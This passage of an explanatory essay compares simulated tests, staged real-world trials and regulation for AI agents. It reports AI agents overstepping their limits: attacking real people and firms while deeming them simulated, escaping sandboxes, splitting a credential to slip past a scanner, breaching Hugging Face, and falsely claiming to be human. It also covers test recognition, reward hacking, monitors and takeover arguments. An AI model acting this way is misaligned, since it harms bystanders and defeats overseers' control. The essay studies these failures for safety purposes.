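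A separate AISI test in July led to similar experiments. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the researchers edited the model's notes to warn that it could harm real people. Before the attack began, the warning reduced the chance of an attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when given explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

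So belief can change behaviour a great deal, but the size of the effect depends on the model, how plain the evidence is and how far the model has already gone. Because a and b therefore aren't fixed properties of the model, they are hard to measure. The replays also have weaknesses, since another language model made up the tools' responses in the longer ones, and every replay began from a record in which a model had already behaved badly or was close to it.

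They also concern models that behaved *worse* when they thought they were in a simulation. They don't show how often a model behaves better because it has recognised a test of its honesty or loyalty, which is the case that worries people who test for sabotage.

### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated version. In each of 150 runs, a model received a capture-the-flag task on a realistic but fake internet, and the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person.

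| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Mythos 5 was clearly the worst. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better, but no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. A low score in this simulation therefore does not guarantee good conduct in reality. Anthropic also warns that the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that nobody knows how often such impossible tasks come up in use.

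The larger difficulty is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model's output correctly described the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the computers as real but the people on them as bots or actors. Its reasoning was much the same in the AISI test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model described GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as "genuinely real", yet apparently treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

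The newer models did severe harm only when they said that their surroundings were simulated. This could mean that they correctly recognised a harmless simulation and would leave real systems alone. It could also mean that they conclude they are in a simulation whenever a task becomes impossible, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet.

Suppose an agent acts harmfully in 60% of the cases it believes are simulated and in none of the others. If it believes half its tests are simulated, it will act harmfully in 30% of them. After deployment, the rate of harm depends on how often it mistakes the real world for a simulation. If it does so in one case in 1,000, it will act harmfully in 0.06% of cases, and if it does so in one case in ten, it will act harmfully in 6%. The 30% test result is compatible with both figures, because tests in simulation cannot measure how often the agent mistakes the real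 world for a simulation.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

Most of the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. Anthropic has signed an agreement for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation will last at least eight weeks and include access to staff and to records beyond the incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR wants such investigations to establish, including whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances and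 whether its conduct can be traced to particular parts of its training.

METR has since published other work on Anthropic, separate from that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own risk report. A METR report of 5 November covered AI's role in Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

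### Does simulated practice teach carelessness?

An agent that practises where mistakes hurt nobody might learn that mistakes are harmless, and act as if that were true in places where they do hurt people. Anthropic raises this possibility about its own models. It says that because many of their training environments are simulations, the models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure.

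In about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and reasoned that this was acceptable in a simulation. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Most of these episodes came from tasks with mock websites or applications, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible.

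But these episodes don't show that training caused the incidents. If training had rewarded the excuse of being in a simulation, the excuse should have become more common, but in Mythos 5 it became rarer. Among the computer tasks that Anthropic examined, its estimated rate late in training was 0.14% for Mythos 5 and 0.21% for Opus 5, even though Opus 5 behaved much better in the replication. Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 attacked real organisations without claiming to be in a simulation.

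Flawed rewards may matter more than a model's belief that its situation isn't real. When Anthropic's researchers looked for biased reasoning of any kind in Mythos 5's training, "this isn't real" accounted for 0.5% of what they flagged. The most common form, at 42.1%, was the argument that the tests wouldn't check something. The company also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that rewarded cheating. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs of a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, while none of the eight ordinary models did.

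Artificial training tasks can also teach restraint. Anthropic has tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason, and it rewards the model only for accepting failure. It left an early set of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Researchers trained another version with more of these tasks, starting from a point midway through Mythos 5's training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both scores come from simulated tests, so they are open to the same doubt as the replication.

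That comparison changed what the tasks rewarded but not whether their consequences were real, so it doesn't show whether simulated practice in itself makes agents careless. To test this directly, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks and rewards, and let only one copy's actions have real consequences. This would be safe for tasks like tidying a spare computer's files but not for the ones that matter most. The idea is still only a plausible hypothesis.

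More realistic simulations should lower t, because the agent would recognise fewer tests, but they would not remove the problem. An agent that has met thousands of convincing fake shops has some reason to suspect that a real one is fake, so r may rise. If t and r become equal, the test predicts the agent's behaviour accurately, but the agent still treats some real customers as if they were simulated.

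A developer can avoid this by training the agent to be equally careful in either case, so that a and b are equal. But this can make it harder to test the full extent of a model's dangerous abilities, because a model that treats every fictional target as a possible real company may not do all it can.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims that the model has no access. The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the environment and the model can reach the internet after all. The shop could likewise tell its agent never to pay more than twenty pounds without approval, instead of assuring it that the money is fake.

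## Trials in the real world before full release

An agent that mistakes real customers for simulated ones will make the same mistake in a trial with real customers. Such a trial therefore shows more directly than the mock shop can how the agent will behave in use, although a spending cap or an approval screen may still give the agent reason to think it is being tested. The shop can introduce the agent in stages, letting it first watch without acting, then act with an employee's approval, then act alone within narrow limits. A developer can also try an agent with its own staff before offering it to a small share of the public.

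### Running silently

In silent running, which engineers often call shadow mode, the agent receives real customers' messages while staff keep handling the cases. A program records what the agent would have done without carrying it out. The shop can see how the agent would handle current products and frauds, and where its decisions differ from the staff's. Someone has to judge each difference, because the staff may be wrong.

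The shop can't directly compare the agent with its staff after the first step where they would act differently. If the agent would have asked for a photograph of the kettle but the employee asks for the order number, nobody learns how the customer would have answered the agent. If the agent would act differently at 10% of steps, only about 35% of ten-step cases contain no difference (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In the rest, the shop has to guess or simulate what would have happened next. OpenAI's replay of old conversations has the same limitation, though silent running uses current messages.

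Decisions that never take effect pose almost no risk to customers, but customers do lose some privacy because another system reads their messages. The shop also has to check that none of the agent's tools affect anything outside the shop. For example, an agent that can search the web might include a customer's name and address in a search, which would send that information outside the shop.

### Acting with approval

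In the next form of trial, the agent writes to customers itself, but an employee has to approve each payment. The shop now sees how people respond to the agent. It can also count the agent's mistakes, as long as it records every rejected payment as a failure. Suppose 1% of the payments the agent proposes are wrong and the employee stops 90% of those. About one proposal in 1,000 then leads to a wrong payment, so a shop that counted only completed payments would estimate the agent's error rate at about a tenth of its true value.

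This trial doesn't show how the agent would behave unsupervised. A short trial also gives little evidence of how long the employee's attention will last. If a tired employee stops only 50% of the wrong payments instead of 90%, five times as many get through, although the agent hasn't changed. An employee who approves actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several of them.

The shop bears most of the financial risk. Customers bear some too, because nobody checks the agent's messages. The employee may get the blame for a mistake he had only three seconds to notice.

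### Acting with few permissions

The shop could instead drop the approvals and limit what the agent can do. If the bank blocks any refund above £20, and the agent handles 50 customers a week with one refund each, it can pay out at most £1,000 a week. The shop learns how the agent handles small claims without human approval.

The shop learns little about large claims from a capped trial, and perhaps even less about fraud. A professional fraudster who finds a story that fools the agent has a reason to wait until the cap is raised before using it, so a trial without fraud may only mean that the amounts were too small to be worth stealing. The cap limits the shop's losses, but the agent could still give one customer's address to another or refuse a valid claim, which costs the customer money.

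### Internal use

Developers often let their own employees use an agent before anyone else. Employees know whom to tell when something goes wrong, and the company can withdraw the agent within minutes. But employees are few, unusually skilled with software and aware that the agent is on trial, so they may miss problems that would trouble ordinary customers. They may also not feel free to refuse to take part.

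In an internal trial, only employees use the agent, but if it has internet access, it can still affect people outside the company.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models run a vending business in simulation and then, with Anthropic, in a real office. In the simulated version, Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each model $500 and charged it $2 a day. It had to find products, email suppliers, restock the machine and set prices. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies from real information about them. A formula stood in for the customers:

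units sold = base sales × price effect × calendar and weather effect × variety effect, plus random variation

Higher prices meant lower sales, and a sunny weekend meant higher ones. No customer could speak to the agent.

Over five runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory. The one person who tried the task spent five hours on it and ended with $844. But the model's results varied widely, and its worst run ended with $476. In its shortest run, it treated an undelivered order as delivered, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account. Every model failed badly in some runs.

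In Project Vend, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025. The fridge, the goods and the customers, who were Anthropic staff, were real. But part of the business was staged, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler and the agent's emails reached only Andon Labs.

The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts and free goods, and it sold them metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. Over two days it also claimed to be a person, promised to deliver goods in a blue blazer, and repeatedly tried to email the company's security team.

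PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that, according to Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, the biggest reason the agent did worse in the real shop was that people could talk to it. The simulation used a formula in place of customers, so nobody could ask the agent for a discount.

The simulation did not cover this problem, and a simulated customer who haggled might have exposed it more cheaply. But the designers would have had to think of including one, and the staff kept coming up with things the designers had not. The simulation did give some useful warning, since in both versions the agent could end a long run by acting on events that never happened. The comparison is loose because the two versions used different models, tools and goods.

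Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A person checked every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

The agent was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Anthropic had added a second agent to act as the first one's chief executive, partly to stop it from giving money away, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

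After some months the staff grew bored with tricking the agent, so Anthropic gave it to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free. Failures in a trial can fall because the agent has improved or because its testers have lost interest. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far".

Andon Labs went on to run more real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales by that month. AI-run stores and cafés followed within a year of the first machine (Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026)). One of them, a shop in San Francisco, made the news when its agent bought too much stock (Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026)). The shop's two assistants are formally employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed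 wages (PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*), so the company that chose to run the trial still has to pay them if the agent ruins the business.

The real shops also improved the simulated one. A later version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, draws on these deployments and adds dishonest suppliers and delays. Greater realism has not stopped models from treating the shop as a simulation. An Andon Labs slide, recorded on the conference website AI Engineer (2026), shows Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers are part of the simulation.

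### What OpenAI learned from internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. When the sandbox blocked it, the model often kept looking for a way around the restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it and used the method, so the harm, though slight, could not be undone.

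In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential to reach other systems' private answers. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them as the program ran, so the scanner never saw the whole credential. It told the user what it was doing. Each step might have looked acceptable to someone approving actions one at a time.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

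- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models got worse at this as a task went on.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and says it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

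This is good evidence that existing tests had missed something important, but weaker evidence that only real use could have revealed it, because the GitHub case happened during an internal evaluation. A longer, closely watched sandbox test might have exposed the same persistence. OpenAI also gave no figures for the replay and warns that the model would not necessarily have attempted the same misconduct again.

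### A small share of users

After internal use, a developer can release the agent to a small random share of the public. The agent then handles requests from people who want a refund and have no interest in testing it. Because these users are chosen at random, the developer can also compare them with everyone else, as the shop did when it tossed a coin to assign discounts.

The trial has to be large enough to find the failures that matter. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks takes

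n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 tasks

Suppose the service handles 500,000 tasks a day. At 1% of them, the agent gets 5,000 a day, so the trial takes six days.

| Share of tasks | Tasks a day | Time for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks | Time for one that occurs once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 6 days | 600 days |
| 10% | 50,000 | 14 hours | 60 days |
| 100% | 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days |

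In every row, the agent fails about three times on average by the end of the stated period. A small trial therefore takes as many failures to reveal the fault as a full release does, but fewer people suffer while the developer works out what has happened. If engineers need two days after the first failure to recognise the problem and withdraw the agent, it will fail about once more in a 1% trial and about 100 more times in a full release.

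Six days is enough only if the tasks are independent. Suppose the 500,000 daily tasks come from 50,000 people with ten tasks each, and the agent fails on every task for one person in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual character in the person's name. The overall failure rate is still one in 10,000. But if a 1% trial uses the same 500 people every day, the chance that any of them is affected is about 5%, however long the trial runs. If it uses a new 500 each day, the chance after six days is about a quarter. The developer should therefore count people as well as tasks.

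Some failures won't appear at this scale. One per cent of the traffic may be too little to overload the payment service or attract organised fraudsters. Complaints may also arrive after the six days are over. Members of the public bear the risk, and many won't know they are in a trial.

### Learning by release

OpenAI presents gradual release as a way to learn. In its words, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Test conditions never perfectly match real use, so it combines tests with limited, monitored deployment that it can pause or roll back. It uses what it learns to improve its tests and safeguards before giving more people access.

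The case for a trial before full release is strongest when the alternative is releasing the agent to everyone at once. That would in effect test the agent on every user, with nobody assigned to watch. But the case depends on early failures being small, somebody noticing them and the developer being able to undo them. These conditions usually hold for an error such as a wrong twenty-pound refund.

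The objection to gradual release is that it tests the system on the public. The developer and later users get most of the benefit from harm to early users. The Spanish-language site Diario TI applies this objection to tests of AI agents, in an article that draws on a piece by Ava Callegari. The site argues that realism does not justify experiments on people who never agreed to take part, and proposes three levels of testing. Agents would start on simulated networks with invented targets, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. They would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for any action that changes something. Someone outside the team that wants to measure the agent's full ability would also have the power to stop the test.

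These proposals are compatible with gradual release and mainly change who gets a say. A developer could ask users whether they want to join, tell them how to reach a person, and pay for any losses. None of this helps bystanders, such as the owner of a stolen card, and Ibo van de Poel's doubts about consent apply fully to them. The developer can protect bystanders only by limiting the possible harm in advance or by not running the trial.

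### When a test reaches outsiders

In the summer of 2026, two sets of tests affected people who had not agreed to them. Anthropic found similar incidents in its own records.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures whether AI models could help a capable attacker, so it tests them under the conditions such an attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one exercise in which seven models attempted a security challenge 122 times. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and left off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

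In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a volunteer who maintains it. The last safeguard was a member of the public who reviewed the code and refused it without knowing there was a test. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

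General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The agents had not escaped containment, but AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, because some runs had faulty instructions.

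In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during internal security tests. They got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and broke into Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a research group, investigated independently. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

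Many of the agents were given tasks that may have been unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access and signs of the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how much it mattered.

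OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The tests ran without the same safeguards because they were meant to find out what the models could do. In that respect, the tests were more dangerous than ordinary deployment.

The two incidents illustrate how hard it is to decide whether a test should allow outside access. Closing every route to the outside may lead testers to underestimate what an agent could do for an attacker, but leaving one open makes the test a real-world trial. If the agent finds a route by itself, the test becomes a real-world trial that nobody decided to run. After its own incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers who use models with weaker safeguards to start with no internet access and to check this before every evaluation. It also asked them to have the model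 try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real test. These rules make accidents less likely, but they also make most such tests less informative about behaviour on the open internet.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act mostly sets conditions for those who want to run real-world tests. Under Article 57, each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a developer tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The sandbox plan may include tests in real-world conditions. The authority can suspend the work if nobody can reduce a serious risk. The developer remains liable for harm to others, but does not face fines under the act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Article 58 covers how the sandboxes operate, and Article 59 the reuse of personal data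 inside them.

Article 60 covers tests outside these sandboxes for systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, which includes software that selects job applicants. The developer must submit a plan to the authorities and get their approval. If they don't respond within 30 days, that can count as approval unless national law rules this out. The test may last six months and can be extended once for up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent beforehand, with an exception for law enforcement. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

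The requirement that decisions be reversible protects participants, but it also keeps the most serious failures out of the test. The consent rules cover only participants, though a mistake might affect other people too.

Refunds are not on the high-risk list, so the shop would not need approval under Article 60. It would still have to tell customers that they were dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious, and comply with consumer and data protection law.

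Amendments in 2026 changed parts of the act's timetable. In the proposal behind them, the European Commission also proposed allowing real-world tests of AI in more regulated products, such as toys and lifts, without making the tests compulsory. The act requires developers to test high-risk systems before they go on the market, and this testing *may* include real-world conditions. Singh and colleagues write that a regulatory sandbox documents approvals, plans and supervision, but cannot by itself show that a system is safe to deploy.

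Rules for automated vehicles go further. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, where many governments agree on vehicle standards, has developed an approach that combines several kinds of evidence. Simulation covers many situations, track tests check selected ones with a real car, and road tests add unscripted traffic. Inspectors also audit the manufacturer's safety work, and the manufacturer reports on how its cars perform in service. The commission's regulation on automated lane keeping requires the independent testing body to carry out or witness a test in real traffic before approval.

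California issues permits for self-driving cars in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without a driver, and deployment to the public. The state can also return a company to an earlier stage. In October 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless testing and deployment permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers.

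None of these rules requires a real-world trial of a general-purpose agent. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, take measures against serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers of such models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers can comply with either law without a staged trial among users.

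A rule like the one for cars would be hard to write for these agents. An inspector can ride in a car on the kind of road where it will operate, but the same agent may handle refunds in one company and edit software in another. Regulators could instead require the business that deploys the agent to run a trial for each risky use. A shop would then have to test the agent on refunds before relying on it for them, and run another trial before letting it handle insurance claims.

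## Failures that cannot be tried out in the real world

A staged trial of the refund agent makes sense because a wrong refund costs little and the shop can switch the agent off. Some researchers expect developers to build AI systems that could take control of the world's computers, factories and weapons, after which nobody could switch them off. If such a system failed this way during a real-world trial, the result would be as disastrous as a failure after deployment.

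The best-known argument about this case is in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2022. He argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". An AI system is aligned if it acts as the people it affects would want. A try is critical if an unaligned system would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) separates this claim into parts and finds that some do not follow from the others.

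### The argument in five premises

Between them, Yudkowsky and Carlsmith supply these premises:

1. At some point, developers will run a system that could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. Carlsmith calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage.
2. If the system uses this ability, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.
3. A test that people are sure to survive must therefore deny the system this ability.
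4. Deployment may grant it, because the system is more capable by then or has more access.
5. Good conduct without the ability need not carry over to a system that has it.

If all five are true, no safe test in the real world can show directly how the system will behave when it matters most. The chance of a takeover is

P(takeover) = P(the system is able to take over) × P(it does so | it is able to)

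A safe test makes the first factor zero, so no system takes over during the test, whatever it would do if it could.

Yudkowsky thinks developers will eventually build such a system, because a careful developer who stops at weak systems can't prevent a less careful one from going further. Carlsmith thinks this isn't certain, and that people should try to prevent any single system from ever getting so much power.

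Good behavior in testing may not continue afterward, for two reasons. A system that wanted control would have no reason to try to take it before it could succeed, so it would behave well until then. A system with no such plan may also behave differently once it is more capable, because it can consider actions that never came up in training.

The argument does not show that disaster is *likely*. Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try too, since the water might contain a deadly poison. People drink it anyway because poison is very unlikely. Engineers sometimes get difficult things right the first time by rehearsing in similar but safer conditions, as they did for the moon landing. A pessimist must therefore also argue that failure is reasonably likely and that people can't learn enough in safer conditions to prevent it.

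Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but doubts that they will learn enough. He compares the problem to the loss of NASA's Mars Observer, which went silent three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and built up during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test parts of the probe in a vacuum chamber, but not under those exact conditions. Its engineers also understood the probe far better than anybody understands the inside of a language model.

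The comparison shows that careful people can fail on a first try, but it can't show how often AI will fail. Other probes worked, including the Viking 1 lander, which operated on Mars for six years.

### Harm before release

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) applies similar reasoning to regulation. Many proposed policies treat an AI system like a car. The developer builds it, someone evaluates it, and it then either goes back for more work or goes on the market. Korzekwa has two reasons for thinking this is inadequate for advanced AI.

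One problem is that nobody can yet evaluate a finished system reliably. In one experiment, for example, Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates rose anyway, because the organisms, which had no intelligence, had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and stop reproducing when they met them.

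The other reason is that an AI system can do harm while developers are still training or testing it. It might manipulate a staff member or exploit a weakness in the hardware to reach the outside world. In 2023 Korzekwa had to support this with much milder cases, such as a program that exploited a bug in a video game to raise its score. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face from inside a test. People stopped that attack, but it is much better evidence that the risk to the public begins before release.

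Korzekwa accepts that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside others. But a law that only required a real-world trial before deployment would apply too late for the systems that worry him. To apply early enough, a law would also have to cover training and the developer's own tests.

### Raising an AI in a closed world

Jacob Cannell accepts that powerful AI is too dangerous to test in the real world, and concludes that developers must test it in simulation. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he proposes to raise AI agents inside "simboxes", or simulation sandboxes. LOVE stands for learning others' values or empowerment, where empowering someone means increasing their ability to shape their own future. His plan is roughly as follows:

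1. The developers choose a design for an agent, including its network architecture and the way it learns.
2. New agents of this design grow up in a simulated world, where they have to cooperate and compete to survive.
3. The story leads them into situations where one agent's choice matters a great deal to the others.
4. Panels of people score how altruistic each choice was. Simpler AI systems learn to predict these scores, so that the developers can judge many more runs.
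5. The developers repeat this in other worlds, with other mixes of agents and at larger scales.
6. They compare designs on both intelligence and altruism, and use the trends to predict how each would behave if it were more powerful.
7. They train the best design once more in the real world.

The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones might look like Minecraft or a realistic film. Cannell expects agents to be selfish when young and become altruistic as they mature, so a single early score would be a poor measure of a design.

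In the most demanding test, one agent wins supreme power over its world. It can keep that power forever at the cost of everyone else's life, or give up its own life to bring the others back and empower them. The developers can also copy the other agents out of several worlds and ask them which winner's world they would rather live in.

Cannell's proposal is a clever answer to the claim that a safe test must deny the system the power to take over. The agent has that power, but only over a simulated world. The result is useful only if the agent thinks that world is real, and the agent must also be unable to get out for the test to be safe.

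Cannell therefore wants to deny the agents any knowledge of our world. Their world would have no computers, and magic would stand in for technology, including for weapons that could destroy everything. The agents would lack even the concept of a simulation. He argues that this ignorance also keeps them contained, because what a mind can do depends on what it has been able to learn. A genius who grew up in a village in 400 BCE would not have worked out how to hack a computer.

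He considers religion a bigger problem than escape. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind, and the judges would not know how it would act without that reason. Designers would have to give the world beliefs that include no judgement after death, or gods who judge something unrelated to altruism.

Today's leading models don't fit this plan, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about computers and some of it about AI tests. To keep that knowledge out, developers would have to train new models only on text from the invented world. Cannell expects language models to help write that text, but what they write might contain traces of the real world.

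He also compares his plan to the simulation of nuclear weapons, which has replaced test explosions. Engineers could check those simulations against records of earlier explosions, but there are no records of an AI takeover.

### Testing a model and testing a procedure

Testing an agent supports different claims from testing the procedure used to train it. Suppose a company sells refund agents. It could train one agent in a mock shop, test it there and install it in a real shop. Or it could use one training procedure in 20 different mock shops, test all 20 agents, and then use the same procedure to train a new agent on the real shop's data.

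| | Testing a trained model | Testing a training procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers release | The network they tested | A new network that they train in the same way |
| What a good result supports | This network behaves well in worlds like the test | The procedure tends to produce well-behaved networks in worlds like the tests |
| What remains uncertain | How the network will behave in a world it has never met | Whether the procedure gives the same result with real data |

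Cannell mainly wants to test the procedure. In *Do we have a plan for the first critical try problem*, an online discussion, a critic worried that an AI that left a simulation would discover that its beliefs about the world were false, with unpredictable results. Cannell replied that his main plan transfers mostly the architecture to the real world, not the AI's memories or even the whole trained network. This also avoids releasing an agent that has learned to care about the inhabitants of an imaginary kingdom instead of real people.

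Cannell thinks this could take little extra compute. Developers already do many exploratory training runs, so if they did N of those in simboxes, they would need N + 1 runs in total. With 20 exploratory runs, the extra run adds 5%. The estimate assumes that simulating the worlds takes little compute compared with running the agents.

But the new network may turn out differently from the earlier ones. A procedure could reliably produce altruistic agents in simboxes and then produce a dangerous one when the agent has access to the internet. Cannell compares an agent design to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which also works on images and video. He would make the simulated worlds varied enough that the real world falls within their range, and introduce the new agent to our world gradually.

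The comparison with transformers leaves out the consequences of failure. Researchers would have lost some time and money if a transformer had failed on video, but if an altruistic design fails in its first real training run and the resulting system is powerful enough, they will not be able to correct the mistake and try again.

### Too little realism and no real people

*Blog post review*, a largely sympathetic assessment of Cannell's proposal, doubts that developers could afford a realistic enough simulation. Simulating a small village might be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopath, but showing how an agent treats outsiders would take a larger society. An agent may also be less ambitious in a small world with few resources than it would be in ours. If the world seems to offer unlimited resources, the agent may try to build something the simulator can't compute, and so discover that it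 is in a simulation.

Cannell replies that the simulator only has to compute what the agents observe, as video games do. Many agents can share most of their network, which reduces the compute needed for large populations, and simple background characters need very little. He also sees no reason for testing altruism to need more realism than testing intelligence. He thinks both are so general that the details of physics hardly matter, whereas a simulation of a nuclear weapon has to get the physics right.

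However, if the other agents share most of their network with the one being tested, they are near-copies of it. The test then mainly shows how the agent treats others like itself, and people will not be like it.

A comment on the review makes the stronger objection that the test needs humanlike minds, and that nobody can simulate those without first copying human brains into computers. Cannell answers that once the agents reach human level, they can play the part of humans for one another. He wants them to learn to help *any* agent, whatever its values, so that they will also help the people they meet.

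Such a general goal may be hard to get right. A simple mechanical puppet can look alive to a person, and an AI that worked to empower puppets would be making a serious mistake. To test for this, the simulated worlds would have to include objects that look like agents and agents that could be mistaken for objects. That would help with confusions the designers had thought of.

The reviewer thinks the approach is promising but would probably fail by default, either because it costs too much to compete with other ways of building AI or because developers release an agent after too little testing.

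### A guarantee across many worlds

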